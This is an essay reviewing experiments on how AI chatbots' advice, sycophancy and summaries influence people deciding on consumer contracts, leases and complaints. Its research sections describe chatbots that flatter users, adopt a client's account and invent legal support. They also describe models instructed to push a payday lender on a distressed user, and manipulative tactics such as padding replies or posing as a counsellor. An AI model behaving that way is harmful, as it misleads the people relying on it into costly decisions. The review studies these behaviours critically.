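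Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. None of the three was an ordinary chatbot, so this result also fits the idea that people want a limited amount of agreement.

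A company that trains its assistant on user ratings could therefore unintentionally make it too gentle about bad contracts. Naveed and Fain found that ordinary models already respond strongly to enthusiasm. When a user said "I really like" a piece of work, the ordinary version's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed a difference, against 65.2% for the accurate version. The work consisted of arguments, poems and mathematics, and another model judged the feedback, but a customer who says she really likes a phone plan should probably still expect a warmer review of it.

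The evidence that this changes what people do is weaker. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of the discussions, with no significant difference between versions. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. People's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version and 3.6% with the ordinary one, but the overall evidence for a difference was borderline after correction for multiple tests.

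In a second experiment, 198 people each used one of the versions to improve an email complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones and another to a property manager about noisy neighbours. The final emails were about equally good with every version. Neither experiment had a group without AI, so neither shows whether any version was better than no help.

### Agreeing with someone and sounding agreeable

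An assistant's tone can vary independently of whether it agrees with the user. Users seem able to tell agreement from some aspects of tone, at least when the contrast is large. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated a highly sycophantic chatbot more than two standard deviations higher than a less sycophantic one for uncritical agreement, but only about half a standard deviation higher for excitement. Naveed and Fain changed agreement and tone together, so they can't say whether people disliked the accurate version because it disagreed or because of its tone.

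Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, tried to separate the two in spoken conversations. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate, on an 11-point scale, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some participants then talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while the others recorded their own views without an AI. In some conversations the researchers told the model to argue for one side or the other, and in the rest they gave it no position. They never told it to persuade anyone.

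The position the model argued for clearly affected people's opinions. Compared with people who talked to no AI, those who heard that feminism had not gone far enough moved 0.96 points towards that view, and those who heard the opposite case moved 0.38 points the other way. Sycophancy had no clear association with opinion change, but it was associated with a better mood, a stronger feeling that the model shared the person's views and a stronger belief that the model had been persuasive.

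This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that flattery predicted choices less well than the arguments did. But Frantzi and colleagues didn't assign sycophancy at random. They used a language model to classify the conversations, and it labelled all but roughly 40 of about 450 as sycophantic. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of almost half a point in either direction. Their measure counted both outright agreement and softened disagreement as sycophancy, so it doesn't fully separate the content of the model's replies from their phrasing.

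The model with no assigned position also moved people 0.37 points towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough. An assistant can therefore favour one side without being instructed to. If a model tends to call arbitration clauses "standard", or to treat every exit fee as a warning sign, that habit might influence more decisions than its friendly tone does. An experiment on contracts should check whether the assistant's advice favours accepting or rejecting the agreement when the user has expressed no preference.

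### Someone who has already decided to sign

Suppose the customer with a 40% chance of moving abroad has decided on Contract F and tells a chatbot she is about to sign. Conlon and Schwardmann's main result predicts that an ordinary chatbot would give her some protection, because it would probably mention something she had overlooked. By their figures, it would change the decisions of only a few in every hundred people like her. Their results predict that an unusually flattering chatbot would give her little or no protection, but would not make her more likely to sign than if she had not used a chatbot.

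Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a sycophantic assistant would harm her, at least compared with one that would challenge her. Their sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict, and that person's perspective, less often. If an assistant paid similarly little attention to the other party to a contract, it might discuss her plans at length and never ask what the phone company can charge if those plans change.

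Neither experiment tested a contract that people could sign or refuse after reading only part of it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had correctly answered questions about each decision, and Cheng and colleagues' participants already knew the details of their own quarrels. Someone who has skipped ten pages of terms has more to learn, so an assistant that has read the whole contract could help her more than the chatbots helped participants in these experiments. But if she pastes in only the price, the assistant's friendly reply may offer little besides support. Naveed and Fain cite a 2026 experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. A customer who has misread a clause is in a similar position.

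Leaning towards an option is also a weaker commitment than having decided on it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had just met each problem, had to chat for at least two and a half minutes, and could earn a bonus for staying engaged. A customer who has already told her friends about her new phone may ask one question, read one encouraging sentence and stop. If the chatbot has access to her earlier conversations, they may also show how much she wants the phone. Ibrahim and colleagues point to evidence that personalisation can increase sycophancy.

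Such a customer may also ask fewer people for advice afterwards. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then thought about discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic version felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough. The difference was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone actually skipped the second conversation. A customer about to sign F who did skip it might miss a warning from a friend who had once paid an exit fee.

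## Experiments on deference to advisers and to signed documents

When a chatbot explains a lease, a tenant may defer to the chatbot, the lease or both. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had little need to defer because they understood each decision before the chat began. Most people don't know enough contract law to check an adviser's claims about it, so the adviser's apparent authority may influence them more than its flattery does.

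### Legal advice from a model and from lawyers

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 288 people in total in *Objection Overruled!*. They wrote 18 short questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real ones on a Reddit forum. GPT-4o answered all of them, and three specialist lawyers answered the ones in their own fields. In the first two experiments, each participant read nine answers from GPT-4o and nine from the lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

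| | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden, first experiment (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, second experiment (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown, first experiment (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People who didn't know the source slightly preferred the model's advice to the lawyers', and a repeat of the experiment found the same. Among those who knew the source, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, mainly because they rated the lawyers' advice higher. The evidence that knowing the source changed people's preference is weak, but telling them that a model had written the advice clearly didn't put them off it.

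In the third experiment, 110 other people rated how likely each answer was to have come from a model or a lawyer. They could tell the two apart, but not well. Given one answer of each kind, they would rate the lawyer's as more likely to have come from a lawyer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Nobody in the first two experiments saw a label, so their preference was a response to the text itself. The model's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (124 words against 170 on average) but scored as harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. Confident answers are also easier to act on, whether or not they are right, and the researchers note that lawyers tend to hedge while models tend to sound sure of themselves.

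Nobody checked whether the advice was right. Two of the published examples show why this matters:

- A council had rejected someone's metal fence and told them to build a plain timber one. The model advised them to comply. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or somewhere like a conservation area.
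- A landlord had told a tenant that her dog was fine, then pointed to a "no pets" clause. Here the model was more encouraging. It said that the landlord's earlier consent could count as a waiver if she had evidence of it, whereas the lawyer called a similar argument hard to make, particularly if the lease allowed changes only in writing.

The model deferred to authority more than the lawyer did in the first case and less in the second. Someone who followed the more confident answer could have given up a fence they were entitled to build, or fought an eviction on a weak argument.

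The participants in these experiments were considering other people's problems, had nothing at stake and couldn't ask follow-up questions. The lawyers were also writing in an unfamiliar format, since they would rarely give a client a single paragraph. The experiments are decent evidence that people find a model's legal advice at least as convincing as a lawyer's, but they don't show that anyone would act on it.

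### Advice that people say they followed

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which 2,302 UK residents talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

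That result may overstate deference, since 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed advice from their chat. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how many people would have done the same thing anyway. Someone the chatbot told to speak to their manager may already have been planning to. People were also reporting to the researchers who had arranged the advice, which may have made them more inclined to say they had followed it.

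Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. This comparison was randomised, so it is better evidence than the overall figure. It suggests that an assistant that remembers a tenant's income and plans might influence her slightly more than one given only her lease.

Luettgau and colleagues also checked whether people followed only trivial suggestions. They had a language model rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and found no clear difference in how often people followed high-stakes and low-stakes advice. People with the most severe problems followed advice least often, but 62% of them still followed it. The researchers didn't assign stakes or severity at random, so people who discussed serious problems may have differed in other ways.

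Following the advice left people no better off in the long run than chatting about hobbies. The study provides little evidence about bad advice because the researchers screened out harmful replies, which made up about 0.09% of the model's messages. It also doesn't show whether people would follow a steered assistant as readily in their own lives.

### A donation that advice barely moved

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured decisions about money directly. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided alone.

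Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. But average donations were similar: £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice.

The paper concludes that neither kind of advice changed behaviour, a slightly stronger claim than the data support. The £4.60 gap between AI advice and no advice could easily be due to chance, but the results are compatible with anything from AI advice lowering donations by about £10 to raising them by about £1. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of advice, because only people in the two advice groups stated a provisional amount before the chat.

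The advisers may have had little effect because they rarely asked people to do anything different. The AI affirmed what the participant wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But when Maier and colleagues asked the same model directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Its suggestions in conversation were much closer than this to what people already had in mind.

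The experiment shows that people can greatly prefer one adviser to another without that preference much affecting what they do. It can't show whether anybody chose badly, because a decision about donating has no correct answer.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. It is easier to say you would feel confident acting on advice, or to tell a researcher two weeks later that you followed it, than to change how much money you give away. The first two studies therefore probably overstate how much AI advice changes decisions.

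Having a firm view beforehand seems to matter a lot. Judging from Maier and colleagues' test statistic, people's provisional donations accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in final donations among those who received advice. People know fairly well how generous they want to be before they speak to anyone, while someone who brings a health or career problem to a chatbot is more likely to want an answer.

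People are probably also more likely to follow advice on questions that call for expertise. Nobody is an expert on how much of a prize another person should donate, but a planning question has an answer that most people don't know. In the fund experiment, where choosing well took some arithmetic, both chatbots and paid human advisers changed many people's choices.

The evidence on how stakes affect deference is weaker. Luettgau and colleagues found no clear relationship, and the donation experiment involved only a chance of winning £97. None of these studies randomly varied the stakes. Higher stakes could make a tenant check an answer more carefully, or make her more anxious for someone to tell her what to do.

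If this account is right, an assistant has most influence when the user has no opinion on a question and cannot check the answer. A tenant may be sure she wants a flat without knowing whether its break clause is normal. A chatbot might then have little effect on whether she takes the flat, but a considerable one on whether she asks the landlord for a better clause.

### Whether users notice manipulation

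Deference would be less of a problem if people could tell when an assistant was manipulating them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Participants read 11 scenarios, each with one reply that used a manipulative tactic and one that didn't, and said whether either felt manipulative or deceptive.

Most participants noticed blatant tactics. In one scenario, a user asked which colour of light would help them sleep, and the chatbot added links to products on Amazon; 31 of the 34 participants recognised this as manipulative. Another chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, and 29 noticed. But only 17 noticed excessive flattery, and 19 noticed a reply padded to prolong the conversation. Participants who thought they understood AI well were not consistently better or worse at noticing the tactics.

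People missed the subtler tactics because flattery looked like ordinary politeness. Some participants paid attention only to whether the reply answered the question, and others trusted the chatbot more than their own judgement. Recognising a tactic didn't always put people off, since some were happy to accept a compliment they didn't quite believe. They were less tolerant of advertising, and only one of the 31 who recognised the product links as manipulative preferred the reply containing them.

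Manipulation was probably easier to spot in this test than in real life, because participants could compare each manipulative reply with a neutral one and the interviewer asked them directly about manipulation. Many people in the shopping experiments failed to notice that a chatbot was steering them. Steering is even harder to notice when a chatbot calls a $400 exit fee "standard" than when it inserts product links. Maier and colleagues also found that the more participants thought an adviser agreed with them, the less manipulative they thought it was (a correlation of about −0.4), so the users who most need to be suspicious of an agreeable assistant may be the least likely to suspect it.

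### Feeling bound by terms nobody read

People defer to contracts as well as to advisers. The abstract of a 2014 article by Wilkinson-Ryan (reproduced in Public Citizen's *Wilkinson-Ryan Article*) says that people see contracts as serious moral obligations, but must also treat them lightly for everyday commerce to be possible.

*Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies of how far people defer to signed contracts when the seller has lied. The studies concern dealings between people and companies, with no AI involved. In the first, a car salesperson tells a customer called William that a payment plan has no fees. William signs without reading the contract, which imposes a $2.99 fee on every payment, and the fees add up to several hundred dollars.

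Among 57 people without legal training, 84% thought a court would probably make William pay, 62% thought he had consented to the fees, and 32% thought it was fair. The figures for 57 students and alumni of Harvard and Yale law schools were 51%, 38% and 21%. The two groups didn't differ significantly on fairness, but people without legal training were much less hopeful that the law would help him.

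The other studies asked people what they would do in the customer's position. The table shows the share who said they would put up with the charge.

| Study and scenario | Seller lied, contract includes the charge | Seller lied, contract doesn't mention it | No lie, contract includes the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, car loan | 73% | 15% | not tested |
| Study 3, car loan | 56% | 21% | 63% |
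| Study 3, phone plan | 44% | 17% | 63% |
| Study 3, mortgage | 66% | 21% | 67% |
| Study 4, car loan | 65% | 30% | not tested |

In every scenario, a clause that the customer hadn't read made participants much more likely to give up. A dishonest company can therefore protect itself by putting the truth in the contract, even if nobody reads it before signing. In Study 2, participants who had seen the clause were also less likely to say they would complain to the company.

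Furth-Matzkin and Sommers conclude that the lie made little difference to whether people thought the customer was bound. That fits the ratings in Study 3, but it doesn't fully fit what people said they would do. With the phone plan, 52% would take some action if the seller had lied, compared with 25% if the contract merely contained an unwelcome surprise, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For the car loan and the mortgage, the gap was only 3 percentage points. People may find it easier to object to an "unlimited" plan with a limit of 1,000 minutes than to a hidden fee on a loan.

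Study 4 tested a simple remedy by having some participants also read a short paragraph saying that, in William's state, a person may be able to get out of a contract if they relied on a seller's deceptive statement, even if the written terms contradict it. The share who would just pay fell from 65% to 26%, and the share who would take legal action rose from 15% to 52%. The article reports recruiting 300 people but its groups add up to 319, a discrepancy too small to explain such a large effect.

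Participants only imagined their reactions, and saying you would sue a car dealer takes much less effort than suing one. The paragraph about the law was also hard to miss in a short survey. A real customer would have to find that information, believe it and decide that a few hundred dollars was worth the trouble.

Giving up isn't always a mistake either. About half of the legally trained participants expected William to lose. In the case behind the phone plan scenario, a California appeal court sided with the customer, but in the mortgage case, a federal appeal court ruled against the borrowers because they'd had a chance to read the documents. The car loan scenario was based on an action by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which ended with the company refunding $1.5 million. Customers like William may do better by complaining to a regulator than by suing.

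The seller's statements in these studies were false. Customers might feel more bound if a seller or chatbot had misled them with true statements, because they would have no obvious lie to point to. Their legal position would usually be weaker too, so accepting the agreement would more often be sensible.

### Agreeing because somebody asked

Social pressure can make people agree before any document binds them. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), Roseanna Sommers and Vanessa Bohns had an experimenter ask people in a laboratory to unlock their phones and let the experimenter take them away and look through them. Nearly everyone handed over their phone. Most people who only imagined the request thought a reasonable person would refuse, and they expected to feel freer to say no than the people who were actually asked felt.

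Participants were asked in person, and the request had nothing to do with a contract. But a tenant might similarly plan to refuse a one-sided clause, then sign anyway when the letting agent holds out a pen. Afterwards, she may underestimate how much pressure she was under, conclude that she could have said no and blame herself.

A chatbot that asks "Shall I complete your order now?" may exert less of this pressure, because the customer has nobody to disappoint and can close the window. An independent assistant might even help by letting a tenant go through the lease at home before meeting the agent. But people may feel awkward about refusing a chatbot they have confided in. We can't tell from the phone experiment which effect would be stronger.

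### When "the contract allows this" is true but incomplete

Suppose William pastes his loan agreement into a chatbot and asks whether the dealer can charge him $2.99 per payment. The chatbot finds the clause and correctly replies that the contract allows the fee. William already suspects that he has to pay any fee he signed for, and because an adviser he trusts seems to confirm this, he drops a complaint he might have won.

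The answer is true, but it doesn't tell William whether he has to pay, because that may depend on what the salesperson promised him. The promise isn't in the document, so the chatbot can't take it into account unless William mentions it. If he thinks only the signed contract matters, he has no reason to do that unless the chatbot prompts him. A chatbot could therefore discourage a valid complaint without flattering anyone, hiding anything or working for the dealer.

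This hypothesis combines results from the advice experiments and the fine-print studies, neither of which tested deference to an adviser and to a document together. There is also good reason to doubt that the effect would be large. Between 44% and 73% of people in the fine-print studies gave up after seeing the clause, with no chatbot involved, so many of those whom the answer might discourage would have given up anyway. The paragraph in Study 4 reduced resignation by 39 percentage points. An assistant that asked William what the salesperson had told him, explained the law and helped him write the complaint could help him more than the narrow answer harms him.

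Study 4 could be adapted to test this. Participants would all hear a salesperson describe the loan, find the fee in the contract and then see one of the following:

1. Nothing further.
2. An unsigned note saying that the contract allows the fee.
3. The same sentence from an AI assistant.
4. The same sentence from the assistant, followed by the paragraph about deceptive statements.

If more people gave up in the third group than in the second, the difference would come from deference to the assistant, since the words were identical. If these two groups gave up equally often, but more often than the first, then repeating the clause would discourage people regardless of who repeated it. The fourth group would show whether one more paragraph could reverse this discouragement.

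In each group, half of the participants should hear the false promise and half should hear no promise about fees. Only the first half would then have a strong reason to complain, so researchers could measure whether that half complains more, as well as the total number of complaints.

If 65% of people with a valid complaint give up after reading the clause alone, detecting a rise to 75% would take about 326 such people per group, so the full experiment would need around 2,600 participants. Ideally, participants would have real money at stake. The researchers could promise a payment without deductions, then take a small fee that the written terms allowed. Participants could complain to an independent adjudicator, and the researchers would refund everyone afterwards.

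A second version should let people talk freely to an ordinary assistant. Some people would mention the salesperson's promise without prompting, and some assistants would ask about it. These conversations would show how often people get the narrow answer, while the first version can measure only how much harm that answer does.

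## Tests and field evidence on assistants that explain contracts

Arbel and Becher argue that "smart readers", software that reads the whole contract on a customer's behalf, might protect people from unfavourable agreements. If software could point out the important clauses in seconds, more customers would know what they were agreeing to, and companies would have a reason to improve their terms. For this to work, the software has to be accurate, and enough customers have to act on the information.

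### Finding unfair clauses

In *Are LLM-based methods good enough for detecting unfair terms of service?*, an early test of accuracy, Frasheri, Bakhtiarnia and colleagues (2024) asked six chatbots 12 multiple-choice questions about each of 220 privacy policies. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, answered only 53.3% correctly, compared with 24.0% for random guessing. Despite the paper's title, the documents weren't terms of service, and many of the questions were about facts, such as whether users can permanently delete their data. The models are also long out of date, and some could process a long policy only after it was shortened. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a current chatbot would interpret a lease.

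*Text to Trust* (2025) is closer to the problem because it used clauses from real terms of service, labelled for unfairness. It compared models trained on such clauses with general models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, that received only an instruction. Full training on labelled clauses gave the best overall results, but the general models had high recall, meaning they caught a large share of the unfair clauses.

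An assistant with high recall can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a contract has 100 clauses, 10 of them unfair, and an assistant flags 9 of the unfair ones and 27 fair ones. Its recall is 90%, but only a quarter of its 36 warnings are correct. A customer might ignore all the warnings or turn down a good contract. A brief search found no score on this task for a model released in 2026, so the accuracy of the chatbots people now use is unclear.

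False alarms can also inflate estimates of how common unfavourable terms are. *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them* (2025) used a language model to look for unfavourable financial terms on 8,979 shopping websites, and found them on 42.06% of the English-language sites among the 100,000 most popular websites. The sites averaged about 210 terms each. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless term in 1,000, it would report an unfavourable term on about 19% of sites of that size that had none. Unfavourable terms are probably common, but the exact share depends heavily on the detector's reliability.

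### What a summary leaves out

Most people who paste a contract into an assistant probably want a summary rather than a list of legal labels. Arbel (2024), in *How Smart Are Smart Readers?*, had several models simplify consumer contracts. On average, the models cut the text to about 30% of its original length and the reading time from 20 minutes 45 seconds to 6 minutes 6 seconds. The language became only about one and a half school grades easier, and some models made it harder.

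Individual clauses showed what can go wrong:

- A simplified arbitration clause from the Wall Street Journal dropped the customer's right to complain to government agencies.
- Netflix's terms said that payments were non-refundable "to the extent permitted by the applicable law". The simplified version said that Netflix couldn't give refunds.
- A simplified Amazon clause said that goods belong to the customer once the carrier has them, but didn't make clear that the customer bears the loss if they never arrive.

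The Netflix error could make someone give up a refund they are legally owed, much as William might drop his complaint after hearing that his loan contract allows the fee. The Amazon version has the opposite problem, because a true statement hides a risk.

These models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer outright mistakes. But any summary that cuts 70% of the words has to omit some details, and which ones it can safely omit depends on the customer. For example, an exit fee hardly matters to someone who is certain to stay for two years. An assistant that doesn't know the customer's plans can't tell how prominently to mention the fee.

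### Predicting a clause from the rest of the contract

Current models encode a great deal of information about what contracts usually contain. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid one clause in each and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers chose from four possible outcomes, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Readers and material | Correct predictions |
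|---|---|
| 465 lay people, three contracts | 55% |
| 48 lawyers and judges, same contracts | 59% |
| Six models, same contracts | 88% |
| The models with only the contract's title and the dispute | 68% |
| The models on 119 other commercial contracts, mostly from 2026 | 87% |
| – hidden clause followed the usual rule | 93.6% |
| – hidden clause reversed the usual rule | 59.8% |

One of the three contracts was between an injured worker and his law firm, which would take 33.3% of any money recovered before it filed a complaint in court. The day after signing, the worker accepted a $60,000 offer directly from his employer. Under the hidden clause, a client who settles without the firm's consent owes the full fee, about $20,000 here. The best models predicted this every time, and 71.1% of lay readers predicted it. The models did just as well on this contract when they saw only its title, so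 they must have relied on the usual terms of such agreements.

Predicting a commercial term is a different skill from judging whether it is unfair. A model that can predict normal terms should be good at spotting abnormal ones, but plenty of normal terms are one-sided. The terms of nearly all the AI products that Newman and Sawicki studied exclude or limit warranties, so "this is a standard clause" would be accurate but wouldn't help a customer decide whether she can do without a warranty.

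The same knowledge becomes a risk if the customer pastes in only part of a contract. An assistant that assumes the missing terms are the usual ones will be right most of the time, but it will miss the unusual terms, which the customer most needs to know about. The 59.8% figure gives a rough idea of this problem, although a language model, not a lawyer, decided which clauses reversed the usual rule. The task also forced the models to answer, whereas a good assistant could ask for the missing pages.

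Models can also choose the most visible number when a different one applies. In a contract for plastic bottles, the buyer had to pay for extra stock that the supplier had made because of the buyer's forecast. In 84 runs, the models correctly predicted that the buyer would have to pay but got the price wrong every time. In 81 of them, they chose the price listed in the contract's first section, but a clause hidden from the models set a different one. Human readers did much better. A model that had seen the clause would probably have done better too, but the error resembles a customer's mistake of looking at F's $30 a month and overlooking what she pays if she leaves.

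### Keen customers and interested operators

A model that scores well on neutral questions may still give bad advice to a tenant who badly wants a flat. A brief search found no test that compared a model's verdicts on the same contract when a keen user and a neutral user asked about it. It also found no test in which the company running the model gained if the user signed.

The closest evidence on the user's side comes from another test by Arbel and Hoffman. For disputes under 145 agreements, they asked models in one session whether one party should win and in a separate session whether the other should. The answers were consistent about 85% of the time. The remaining 15% gives some idea of how often the wording might change a verdict, but some of those inconsistencies could be random variation, and neither question indicated which answer the asker wanted.

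A client with something to win may have more influence on a model's answer. *DLawBench* (2026) tested models in multi-turn legal consultations and found that they could adopt a client's version of events without checking it, or invent legal support for it. This sycophancy is hard to notice because the answer looks professional and may cite real law. However, the clients were seeking advice on legal problems, and models may respond differently to someone eager to sign a contract than to someone with a grievance.

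A proper test would keep the contract fixed and change only what the user says. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) sorts the ways people word an opinion into 21 types. These cover, for example, how confident the user sounds, how much social pressure the wording applies and what is at stake. Researchers could adapt them into messages such as "I'm about to sign and I'm so excited" and "I'm not sure about this one".

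Scoring the replies would need some care. A tenant who loves a flat gets more out of living there, so a more favourable verdict might be perfectly reasonable. The clauses that the assistant lists, and the amounts it gives for them, shouldn't change with her mood. If the exit fee disappears from the reply when she sounds excited, that is sycophancy. (How flattery affects what people then choose is a separate matter, and Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that ordinary amounts of it do less harm than one might expect.)

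The evidence on operators is stronger and more worrying. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), researchers instructed models to promote a sponsor's products. Ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, recommended a payday lender to a user in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 trials. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o each did so in all 100 trials. When a user asked to book a flight with a particular airline, GPT-4o brought up the sponsor's flight instead in 79 of 100 trials.

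A payday loan is a contract, and often an expensive one, so this test is about as close to the question as the model-only tests come. But the models recommended a lender rather than reviewing the terms of a loan, and nobody borrowed any money. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may refuse more often. According to the paper, a user can counter the sponsored recommendations by adding a short request for a table. That is easy for anyone who thinks of it, but people seldom notice that an assistant is steering them.

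An assistant may push a sale without the operator asking it to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) gave models business decisions in which an executive had a personal stake. In one case, a chief executive's bonus depended on an income target the company was going to miss by $30,000, and ending a research programme would save $75,000. The paper describes how models can mention the bonus but treat it as a business reason, when they should treat it as a conflict of interest. A letting agent's assistant might likewise mention the agent's commission without treating it as a reason for the tenant to be careful.

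*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) asked models to summarise court cases for different legal roles, such as a defence attorney with a client in a similar situation, and found that the role systematically changed what the summaries included. An assistant working for a landlord could therefore summarise a lease in the landlord's favour even if it isn't told to promote the lease, though nobody seems to have tested this.

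### A reading tool that felt better than it worked

Even accurate advice that serves the user's interests protects people only if they take it in. In *TermSight*, Huang, August and Sundaram first watched 20 people read the terms of popular websites. Seventeen mostly skimmed, and thirteen said the layout seemed designed to hide important information. One found the rules on returns in section 13, under the title "Additional Terms".

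The researchers then built a reading tool, also called TermSight. It puts a one-sentence AI summary next to each passage, links the summary to the original wording, and uses colour to show how relevant the passage is and whether it favours the company or the user. In the trial, 20 participants each read two sets of real terms for ten minutes, one with TermSight and one with an ordinary reader that had a table of contents.

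| | TermSight | Ordinary reader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 6 | 2.00 | 2.15 |
| Correct facts recalled | 1.54 | 1.30 |
| Participants who preferred it | 19 | 1 |

Neither difference in the first two rows was significant. With 20 participants, the trial could easily have missed a modest improvement, and ten minutes is a short time for 14 or 15 policies. The test questions also required people to read the original text, so relying on the summaries would have earned them little credit.

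Participants using TermSight rated their own understanding higher and were more confident that they had found the relevant information. A tool that makes people feel better informed without actually informing them better might make them more willing to sign. Huang and colleagues measured understanding but not acceptance or outcomes, so we don't know whether anyone would have turned down a service because of what TermSight showed them.

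### Factory workers and predatory apps

People who can't read the contract at all might gain much more from an assistant. For *(Mis-)Informed Consent*, Pervez, Ullah and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 workers at a factory in Lahore, Pakistan. Only two could read a finance app's privacy policy and explain what it meant, and 17 could read no more than single letters. Eight relied on relatives or shopkeepers to install apps for them, so they may never have seen the requests for access to their contacts or photos. Access to contacts matters because some loan app operators threaten a borrower's relatives when a payment is late.

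The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to turn the privacy policies and permissions of 50 apps into short, simple summaries, then had the summaries translated into Urdu and recorded as speech. Two lawyers reviewed ten summaries and found no invented practices, although two of the summaries needed small corrections. Participants rated how confident they felt about installing a financial app after seeing its app store page, again after hearing the recording, and a third time after seeing deliberately alarming pictures of what could go wrong, one of which showed a stranger tracking a home.

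Before the recording, 88% of the men and 73% of the women felt confident. Afterwards, 86% of the men and 42% of the women described themselves as cautious. The pictures raised these figures to 94% of the men and 92% of the women.

The direction of the change is believable, but the numbers have problems. The men's initial ratings add up to 109%. Only ten women took part, so if each gave one rating, every percentage for women should be a multiple of ten. The study also had no comparison group that gave repeated ratings without hearing a recording. Participants may have guessed that the interviewers wanted them to be more careful.

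More importantly, Pervez and colleagues don't report separate results for harmful and harmless apps, so it's unclear whether the workers became better at telling them apart. A picture of a stranger outside the house might put people off a good banking app too. The study tested understanding only at the start. After that it measured how confident people said they were, which is the nearest any of these trials came to measuring acceptance. It didn't record whether anyone installed an app or lost money.

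### Help with complaints after signing

The best evidence on outcomes concerns people who have already signed. Shin, Kim and Shin, in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models in US consumer financial complaints*, analysed 1,134,512 complaints sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, between March 2015 and March 2024. Using a detection program, they found that the share of complaints a language model had probably written or edited rose from almost zero before ChatGPT's release to 9.8% in March 2024.

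After ChatGPT's release, companies granted relief, such as a refund or a correction, for 49.3% of complaints probably written with AI and 39.9% of those probably written without it. This gap doesn't show that AI helped, because people who use ChatGPT may differ from those who don't, for example by having stronger cases or being more persistent.

Shin and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables, which affect the result only by changing whether people use AI. Their instruments were the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home, both measured in the complainant's zip code. People in areas with higher shares were more likely to use AI for their complaints.

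The simplest version of the method works like this, with invented numbers:

1. In one group of areas, 5% of complainants use AI and 40.0% of complaints succeed.
2. In another group, 15% use AI and 40.7% succeed.
3. If the areas differ in no other way that affects success, 10 extra points of AI use produced 0.7 extra points of success.
4. Using AI therefore raises a person's chance of success by 0.7 / 0.10, or 7 points.

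The estimate depends on the third step, which economists call the exclusion restriction. Even a very small difference between areas can change the estimate a lot. If complaints from the second group would have succeeded 0.3 points more often anyway, the true effect would be only 4 points.

Using instrumental variables, they estimate that AI raises the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9), controlling for the date, the state, the type of product and problem, the content of the complaint, and local income and education. The method assumes that the instruments affect relief only through AI use. To check this, they looked at 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT and found no significant link between the instruments and relief. This is reassuring, but it can't rule out that the instruments had a small direct effect on relief, or one that appeared later.

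There is also some reason to doubt the narrow confidence interval. The two instruments explain only a tiny part of who used AI. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the simple method above would give a margin of error of tens of percentage points. Shin and colleagues used a more complex method, so much of the precision probably comes from its assumptions about the mathematical form of these relationships. The detector also makes some mistakes, and it can't distinguish between using AI to fix the grammar and using it to build the argument.

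Three experiments with 1,010 participants support the direction of the effect without relying on instrumental variables. Participants acted as complaint handlers and rated how likely they were to offer compensation on a scale from 1 to 7. Complaints that ChatGPT had edited without changing the facts scored about 0.3 points higher than unedited ones in two experiments, and 0.17 points higher in the third, where edited and unedited complaints were of similar length. The decisions were hypothetical, but most participants had worked in finance.

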